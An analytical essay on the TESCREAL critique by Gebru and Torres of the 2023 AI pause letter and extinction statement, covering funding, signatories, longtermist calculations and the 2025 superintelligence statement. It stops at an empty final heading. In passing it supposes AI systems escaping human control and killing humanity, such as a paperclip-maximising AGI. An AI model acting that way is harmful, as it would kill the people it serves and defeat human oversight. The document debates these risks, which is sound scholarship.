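# The TESCREAL critique of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

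## The two open letters and the TESCREAL label

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit, published a one-sentence warning of human extinction from AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and several allies responded that both warnings grew out of a family of techno-utopian ideologies and drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. This is the TESCREAL critique, named after Gebru and Torres's acronym for those ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

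### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Work on existing systems could continue. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) pointed out that FLI had not defined "powerful". FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

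The signatories argued for a pause because laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control", and nobody was planning for the consequences. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether automation should take even the fulfilling jobs, whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The first two questions were about systems already on the market and the last two were about machines that nobody had built, though the letter does not use the word "extinction".

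During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Liability and watermarks would apply to AI of any capability, including the systems available in 2023.

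Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. According to FLI, the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Any ideology in the wording is therefore primarily that of the small group who drafted it. Claims about why thousands of other people signed need separate evidence.

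The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 28 and 29 March. Somebody had shared the embargoed text on social media too early, and people maliciously added false names before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was ready to check them. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio. FLI's copy from 5 May shows 27,565 signatures. A year after the letter's date, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number at more than 30,000. FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, which means nearly nine in ten of the names had arrived within six weeks of publication.

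### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.

CAIS kept the statement short deliberately. It explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement would open up discussion and let experts who took those risks seriously see how many others did too. Unlike FLI, CAIS did not ask for a particular policy, and it gave no reasons. A signature therefore shows very little about why someone signed, since a person who counts unborn generations and a person who fears only for people now alive could both sign it.

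Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the extinction statement, as did Bengio and Russell. So did the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of these three was among the prominent signatories FLI listed under the pause letter in May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" in the release, and urged industry and governments to confront the risk of extinction as well. CAIS therefore meant people to attend to both kinds of risk, though the press release can't show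 whether the statement had that effect.

### Gebru, Torres and "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru had studied harm from AI for years before the letters. According to *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* in Communications of the ACM, she joined Google in 2018 hoping to change the system from within. She led an Ethical AI team there until December 2020, when, according to The Markup, Google fired her after a controversy over a research paper and after she had raised issues of workplace discrimination. She then founded the non-profit Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

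In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, systems that learn to predict text, had become too big. Google's BERT had 340 million adjustable parameters; Switch-C, two years later, had 1.57 trillion, more than 4,600 times as many. The paper cited an estimate that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also worried about the data. Text from the internet over-represents dominant viewpoints, and when a collection is too large to document, the model picks up its prejudices without anyone noticing. They argued that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, and that readers supply a meaning that is not there. They recommended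 weighing environmental impact and financial cost first, curating data carefully, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models.

In the pause letter, FLI cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as part of the "extensive research" showing profound risks from AI with human-competitive intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the paper's lead authors, objected on Twitter almost at once. She said the harms she and her colleagues had described had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.,'" as quoted by Kahn. The paper's listed authors replied together through DAIR on 31 March. Both camps wanted the rush to larger models to slow down, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

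Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction who belonged to the longtermist movement for many years. Before 2017 they wrote for FLI. By Torres's account, the institute ousted them and took down their writing after they turned against it and argued for, among other things, a moratorium on AI development. Torres has also treated extinction by AI as a worthy subject, publishing an opinion piece in *The Washington Post* in August 2022 under the headline "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind".

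### The seven ideologies

Torres defined the terms in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article of June 2023, and more briefly in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru. Without the polemic, the seven are these:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically, for instance to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
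- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which flourished around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s and has mostly merged into its successors.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will start to improve itself, race far beyond human intelligence and so help to bring about a world of abundance.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is the hope that humans will merge with machines, settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe.
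- Rationalism here means the effort to reason better that grew up around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
- Effective altruism is the movement to find out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with one's money or career.
- Longtermism, which came out of effective altruism, is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

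Opponents of the label rarely dispute the individual definitions. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes transhumanism in nearly the same terms as Torres, even using the same example of echolocation, but doubts that the combined label is informative.

The critique of the letters relies mostly on longtermism, because longtermism supplies a reason to rank extinction above other harms. Torres illustrated the reasoning with Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people living in computer simulations. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If all these lives count equally and are multiplied by their probability, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 10^40 saves 10^18 lives in expectation, several hundred million times the number of people in poverty. Anyone who accepts that calculation will put existential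 risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential, ahead of almost everything.

However, the definition does not require anyone to accept the sum. The phrase "among the most important considerations" allows for others, and Torres granted in the conversation with Gebru that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian. A person can also fear extinction without being a longtermist, because it would kill the eight billion people now alive.

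### Why one bundle?

Torres set out the acronym in a Twitter thread on 13 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter became public. It began as shorthand for a long list of isms in an academic paper that Torres and Gebru were writing on the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The timing shows that the two did not invent the label to discredit the letter, but also that they had an explanation ready before they could know who would sign it.

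In the thread, Torres gave four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one: shared roots in eugenics, overlapping communities, a linked worldview, and influence on AI researchers. Their later texts explain the argument in more detail.

Transhumanism is the link between the TESCREAL ideologies and eugenics. Followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, was also an early transhumanist, and Torres regards transhumanism as eugenics that uses technology instead of breeding. Its defenders call their version liberal, in contrast to the coercive programmes of the twentieth century, but Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. This ancestry is weak evidence about the people behind the letters. In a footnote to the pause letter, FLI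 named eugenics and heritable changes to human genes among the dangerous technologies on which society had "hit pause", and offered them as precedents. The footnote cannot settle what the drafters believed, but it is some evidence against seeing them as heirs of the eugenics movement.

Torres's favourite example of the overlap between communities is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Connections like these are easy to document for leading figures, but they don't measure how common the views are among everyone else.

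The worldview centers on a future of abundance and immortality in which "posthumans" spread among the stars. AGI is the most direct way there, but it might kill everyone instead. On Torres's reading, the "doomers" who dread AGI and the "accelerationists" who want it quickly share the same utopia and differ mainly over the odds of disaster. This step is important to the critique because it allows the critics to treat a call to stop building more powerful AI as part of the movement that wants to build it.

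As evidence of influence, Torres points to Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and invested early in DeepMind, and to Musk and Altman, who helped start OpenAI. The Truthdig article concedes that profit also drives Microsoft and Google, and presents ideology as the other part of the explanation.

It is less clear who counts as a "TESCREAList". Early in that article, the word means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, Torres applies it to anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. The difference matters for any claim about signatories. An effective altruist who is also a longtermist but finds cosmism absurd counts only under the looser definition.

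The academic paper came out in April 2024, more than a year after the thread, in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Gebru and Torres summarise its thesis in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the values behind much of the push for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century" and that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist in the movement. The result, they say, is systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views.

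The critics draw on primary texts by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and financial ties, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources suit a thesis about leaders and institutions, but they would not show how common the ideologies are among tens of thousands of signatories. The paper is also mainly about why people build AGI, so the critics have to extend its argument to explain why people warn against it.

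That extension contains two factual claims. The first is that people wrote and signed the warnings because they held TESCREAL beliefs. The second, the distraction argument, is that talk of extinction takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms such as bias, exploited labour, data theft and the concentration of power. Either could be true without the other, since a warning motivated by longtermism might still not distract anyone. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the distraction argument without mentioning ideology. In a tweet on 29 March 2023, which Kahn quoted, he complained that the pause letter "makes it harder to tackle real, already occurring A.I. harms".

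## What the critics wrote about the two letters

### The DAIR statement

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who are credited with writing "Stochastic Parrots", answered the pause letter on 31 March 2023, three days after it became public. In the DAIR statement (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm done by AI systems already in use. That is harsher than the usual definition of longtermism, which lets other considerations count too. They did not use the word TESCREAL, but they expressed part of its meaning when they described FLI as a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people.

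The critics applied their claim about ideology to FLI, not to the signatories. They wrote that such a letter from FLI did not surprise them, but that they were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who had signed it and by the favourable press coverage. Their claim therefore does not explain why everybody else signed.

Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks and other means of telling real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the sensible parts, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They said the letter left out three present harms entirely: companies exploit workers and steal data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a handful of firms; synthetic media reproduce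 systems of oppression and endanger the information people rely on; and power is concentrating in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

The point about workers and data is fair, because FLI wrote nothing about either kind of exploitation. The other two points are overstated, because FLI asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, called for watermarks and legal liability, and wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru and colleagues quoted and endorsed that last statement.

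DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that talk of powerful digital minds makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text on the screen. Gebru and colleagues thought this led people to trust ChatGPT's output uncritically and to credit the machine with choices that a company made. They wanted builders, rather than the systems they build, to be held responsible for what the products do. They therefore called for regulation to ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media, to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to put the burden of making generative systems safe on those who build and deploy them. The statement's opening summary also calls for "preventing exploitative labor practices."

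Gebru and colleagues also distrusted academics who were enjoying an AI boom and had close financial ties to Silicon Valley. They wanted to give a say instead to migrants who face digital border walls, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work is taken by companies, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They objected to FLI's talk of helping society "adapt" to disruption, arguing that the race to build larger models was a series of profit-driven decisions rather than a fixed path. FLI presumably agreed that the path wasn't fixed, since it called for a pause. They also objected to a footnote in which FLI listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, because eugenics has done actual harm since the nineteenth century and still does.

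### The quarrel over a citation

FLI cited twelve pieces of research to support its warning. Four of the experts behind that research complained to the press or on Twitter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell said that FLI took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities that suited its supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She told Reuters that "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks."

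Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter.

The citation of "Stochastic Parrots" is hard to defend by Tegmark's own rule. It is attached to a sentence about AI with human-competitive intelligence, but Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had argued that language models do harm without understanding anything. FLI could have cited them for the weaker claim that large language models are risky, which they would have accepted. The citation was careless, but it is not evidence of longtermism. Hendrycks, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter.

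### Was it hype?

FLI based its picture of where AI was heading partly on what the industry said. In the letter, as reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), FLI quoted OpenAI's remark that laboratories might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and answered, "That point is now." The critics had reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI had a product to sell and was not a neutral source.

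The talk of human-competitive AI has held up well as a forecast, though. The evaluator METR estimates the length of software task that an AI agent can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026, according to the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 6.5 hours. Both numbers are noisy, but the trend implied that task length was doubling every three to four months or faster, and stronger models have come out since. Anyone who used "hype" to mean that such systems would not soon compete with skilled people was wrong.

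Some of the criticism still holds. Gebru and colleagues objected partly to language that implies AI has a mind, and a program doesn't need a mind to finish nearly two days of work. A long time horizon also doesn't show that AI will escape human control, although it makes that worry less far-fetched than it seemed in 2023.

The critics' claims about accountability don't depend on AI systems being weak. If GPT-4 was a crude text generator, OpenAI was responsible for what it generated. If a later system can work for a day without supervision, its maker is responsible for more. Neither do the claims about disclosing training data and the treatment of workers depend on weak systems. A reader can reject the charge of hype and still support every regulation in the DAIR statement.

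*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published on fast.ai the day after the extinction statement, similarly argues that the greatest risks of technology have come from people who used it to gather power and wealth. It adds that the industry leaders who signed were in the best position to do this, and that the regulation they favoured would entrench them. CAIS had asked for no regulation, so this is a complaint about what those executives proposed elsewhere. The argument does not depend on a theory about posthumans, and it would apply equally to Altman whether or not he knew about longtermism.

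### The "moderate" position and a very large number

In an article of 15 June 2023 for Truthdig, Torres applied the whole acronym to the pause letter. Torres placed FLI between "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers developing AI a moral obligation. Torres classed FLI as "moderate" because it treated the dangers as real but surmountable and asked only for a six-month pause. The pause letter is slight evidence that FLI shares the other camps' utopia, because FLI held out a "flourishing" future with AI but wrote nothing about posthumans or settling space.

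To show how longtermists weigh that future, Torres quoted a calculation by Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, and that somebody reduces existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That reduction is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20, so the expected gain is:

10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

The quoted sentence gives the value as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 lives. The inputs yield a number ten billion times larger. The mismatch doesn't affect the argument, because both numbers are far larger than the eight billion people now alive.

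If only living people count, the same tiny reduction in risk would save 8 × 10^9 × 10^-20 lives, less than a billionth of one person and too little for anyone to act on. But if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll among people alive today is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. A policy that removed a tenth of that risk would save eight million people in expectation. Longtermism is therefore needed to justify action only when the probabilities are tiny, and Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100 and do not make major life changes over one-in-a-billion chances.

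Torres's more serious charge was that neglecting or even harming people alive today could look justified if the worst part of an AI catastrophe is that trillions of people will never be born. Bostrom had called catastrophes that spare humanity's long-term future "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to form a viable population, so that there would still be a chance of reaching the stars.

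Brennan replies that philosophers mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people. Longtermism can also strengthen the case for ordinary causes. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, which would matter more to a longtermist than to anyone else. Brennan sees the real dispute as factual, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI whatever their philosophy. That seems to explain why a person might sign a warning, but it does less to answer concerns about what Yudkowsky would sacrifice to prevent the disaster.

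### Three kinds of extinction

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023), published four days before the Truthdig article, addressed the CAIS statement. Torres conceded that not every signatory was a TESCREAList, but argued that many notable ones were and that the TESCREAL worldview was the main impetus for such statements. They cited CAIS's funding and the influence of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their main argument, however, was about what the word "extinction" means.

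Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction occurs when it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The standard example is an AGI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms.

| Scenario | Terminal | Final | Normative |
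|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills everyone and leaves no successor | Yes | Yes | No |
| The paperclip AGI kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conscious digital posthumans succeed us and the last humans die out | Yes | No | No |

In the paperclip case, the AGI succeeds us but fills the universe with nothing of value, which makes the extinction normative but not final. According to Torres, TESCREALists ultimately care only about these two kinds of extinction, so they would dread the paperclip AGI but welcome the conscious posthumans. On this view, anyone who values our species as it is should be wary when such people warn of "extinction".

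Yet the paperclip AGI would be a catastrophe on either view, because it would kill eight billion people and end the future that longtermists value. Torres's distinction raises doubts about some signatories' motives and the future they want, but it has no bearing on whether AI might kill everyone or whether governments should try to prevent it.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) starts from a "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction would be bad only for such reasons, so they would see nothing bad in it if everyone freely chose not to have children. People who hold a further-loss view also count the value of everything that would never happen, so they think even voluntary extinction could be a tragedy.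 Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still finds "very strong reasons to do everything we can to avoid human extinction" by catastrophe.

Torres disagrees with the CAIS statement partly on a matter of fact. In 2025, Torres was "quite skeptical" of the doomers' case. They had been more worried in the *Washington Post* piece, which *Could Artificial Intelligence Extinguish Mankind?* (Nelson, 2022) dates to 31 August 2022. *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* (Tangermann) reported that Torres imagined a superintelligence pursuing world peace by launching every nuclear weapon, and wrote that AI research "must slow down, or even pause". Torres wanted governments to decide for researchers if they refused, and FLI asked for much the same seven months later.

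The argument about meaning matters in practice once the immediate danger has passed. Two people can agree to prevent "human extinction" even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to replace it with something better. Torres calls such agreement potentially superficial, and CAIS's 22-word statement does not distinguish between the two aims.

It is less clear how many signatories want humanity to be replaced. Some of the bluntest evidence in the Salon article comes from people who were not warning about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully expected the human race to be in its last century, and Google co-founder Larry Page feared that "AI paranoia" would delay a digital utopia. Ord and Bostrom wrote that humanity should be free to transform itself, which is a weaker claim than saying the death of the last unmodified human would be no loss.

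### Can one label cover both sides?

Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who push for delay are responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats share the premises of liberal democracy. Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it, when an effective altruist can fear advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

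Torres (2026), in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, answers that disputes within the TESCREAL bundle show the "narcissism of small differences". Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist. Both want superintelligence to spread through the universe. According to Torres, the one significant difference is that Yudkowsky insists superintelligence must first adopt our values, so that people like him can survive into the utopia.

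That difference matters to anyone who might die, and it determines whether someone calls for a shutdown or for faster development. If the same worldview leads one person to demand a pause and another to oppose it, the worldview alone cannot explain why the first person signed. It may still explain why both treat superintelligence as the central question of the age, which is the more defensible version of Torres's claim.

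The shifting definition of "TESCREAList" also affects the claim about the extinction statement. In Salon, Torres defined the term loosely as someone who "accepts more than one" of the ideologies. The "many notable signatories" Torres counted as TESCREALists could therefore include an effective altruist who accepts longtermism out of concern for future generations but has no wish to create posthumans.

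### The case in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Torres was focusing less on the letters and more on the replacement of humanity. In the ZNetwork interview *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres told the journalist Doug Henwood that a "pro-extinctionist stance" is a key part of the TESCREAL utopia. Torres used the term both for the investor Peter Thiel, who wants posthumans with biological bodies, and for those who want digital posthumans.

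Torres is more careful in a peer-reviewed article from the same year, defining pro-extinctionism as the view that it would be better for humanity not to exist. Longtermists such as Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants of comparable moral status as "human", and on that definition they regard extinction as a terrible loss. Some versions of transhumanism and longtermism become pro-extinctionist only if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* alone.

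The 2026 essay contains evidence for both the broad charge and the narrower one. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." The quote is much stronger evidence than Moravec's or Page's remarks because it comes from the best-known doomer. But Torres also reports that Jeffrey Ladish wants a superintelligence that lets willing people become digital and leaves everyone else to live in peace.

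In the same essay, Torres adds the requirement that a TESCREAList must believe we ought to create a posthuman species, and notes that Gebru may not share this interpretation. Torres also maintains that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, though many never say so. A reader on LessWrong guessed that the figure was 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley. Neither cited a survey. Under the new requirement, Torres would need evidence that a signatory wants posthumans to be created, since a grant from an effective altruist or a friend in the movement is not enough to make someone a TESCREAList.

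## Who signed, who paid and what reasons they gave

The signatures don't show why people signed, so the claim that ideology explains the warnings has to rest on other evidence. Torres relied partly on evidence about funding.

### The money behind FLI and CAIS

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Elon Musk paid for an academic grant programme in AI safety shortly after FLI's founding in 2014. In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) noted that FLI's main subjects, AI and biotechnology, are top priorities for effective altruists. Several Musk Foundation grantees said their main contact was Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player turned philanthropist who is active in effective altruism. Yet Fortune found "few obvious signs" that the movement had shaped Musk's giving, so his motive is uncertain.

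FLI's biggest donor "by far" is not Musk but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021. Part of the gift serves as an endowment. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* put 2024 spending at $17 million and income from individual and new donors at $85,000, with the endowment covering the difference. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to charities, and again did little fundraising. With these reserves, FLI does not have to please Musk from year to year, and it now refuses money from his AI company. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions.

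Jaan Tallinn is a better example for the critics. He has given money to FLI and has sat on its board since the beginning, as one of five directors. The earlier version of the finances page named him as the one exception to the rule that donors do not influence FLI's positions. Because FLI's staff drafted the pause letter, Tallinn's board seat is evidence that the circle Torres describes is connected to the organisation behind the letter.

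Torres made a stronger claim about CAIS, writing in Salon that at least 90% of its funding came from the TESCREAL community. That percentage depends heavily on which of Torres's definitions of a TESCREAList is used. If a foundation grew out of effective altruism and also supports longtermist projects, all of its money counts under the loose definition, but perhaps none does under the 2026 definition.

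If the 90% figure is right, it would help to explain why CAIS exists, why it chose extinction as its subject and how it could afford to collect signatures, but not why a professor agreed to sign when CAIS got in touch. A signatory who depended on a grant from FLI or CAIS would have had a reason to oblige them, but that reason would be financial, and the critics would have to show it for each person.

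### The names on the lists

Some signatories fit the TESCREAL label, at least in its looser sense. Torres could cite Tallinn and Musk, who signed the pause letter, and Altman, who signed the extinction statement.

Other signatories are much harder to classify. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement, as did Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Not every signatory was a TESCREAList, then, as Torres had already conceded. To estimate the proportion who were, somebody would have to draw a sample of signatories and ask them, because each side can pick individual names that suit it.

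### What the early signatories said

Struckman and Kupiec wrote *Why They're Worried* (2023) for a course while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 contributed (26%), 21 by speaking with them and the rest by filling in a form.

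The sample is small and skewed, as Struckman and Kupiec admitted. It over-represents people with public email addresses and people at MIT, where FLI's president, Max Tegmark, is a professor. We can learn little from it about the tens of thousands who signed after publication. Still, the early signatories matter most here, because FLI had approached hundreds of experts personally and their names gave the letter its credibility.

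Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed anyway, mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

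Struckman and Kupiec also wrote that no "large majority" of the signatories envisioned the letter's apocalyptic scenario. This could mean either that most rejected the scenario or only that fewer than a large majority accepted it. They wrote more clearly elsewhere that a few interviewees shared FLI's focus on existential risk, while many were far more preoccupied with current problems. Vardi told them that "doomsday is not upon us."

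Most interviewees worried about jobs. Several brought up propaganda, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, or the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that Kenyan content moderators earned a tiny fraction of an average Meta salary and got no psychological support for the disturbing material they had to watch. He signed the pause letter, although he shared the concern for exploited workers expressed in the DAIR statement.

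James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. A longtermist would accept that argument, but someone who had never thought about the far future could accept it too.

These accounts cannot show how many signatories held TESCREAL beliefs. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, weeks after the DAIR statement, when signatories had some reason to stress present harms and distance themselves from talk of apocalypse. People may also leave out beliefs that seem too obvious to mention. Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire covered AGI, misaligned AI and the need for a moratorium, but not longtermism, transhumanism or effective altruism. The accounts do show that many of the experts who gave the pause letter its authority had reasons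 for signing that don't require TESCREAL beliefs.

### Second thoughts about "extinction"

Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of the people who signed the extinction statement, but Schneier, one of the signatories, explained his reasons within days. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

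Schneier is only one signatory, and an unusually candid one, but his mistake shows that CAIS had made the statement so short that a person could sign it while disbelieving what most readers took to be its main point. In the same post he agreed with the fast.ai essay, which suggested that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. The essay offered no survey to support this, so it remains a guess, as would a claim that most signatories were longtermists.

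Torres gave a different explanation on the day CAIS published the statement. "Extinction would directly affect the elite, which is why they care about mitigating risks," Torres wrote on Twitter, as quoted in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), which marks the quotation as edited. This may well be true of some signatories, but it fits poorly with the argument from ideology, because fear for one's own life is an ordinary motive that doesn't depend on ideology.

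### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a tougher demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

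The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Bannon and the Sussexes are unlikely to share a single philosophy of the future. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to reach for it, which is nearly the opposite of the TESCREAL hope.

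FLI's wording is compatible with that hope, though. A transhumanist who looks forward to superintelligence once it is safe could sign, and so could a bishop who hopes scientists never agree that it is safe.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a US poll alongside the statement and described it in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A campaigner's own poll deserves some suspicion, and Tegmark overstated this one's results. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo, but he announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone without an opinion as an opponent. Even if the poll greatly exaggerates support, the view is far too common to be confined to a few subcultures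 around San Francisco.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

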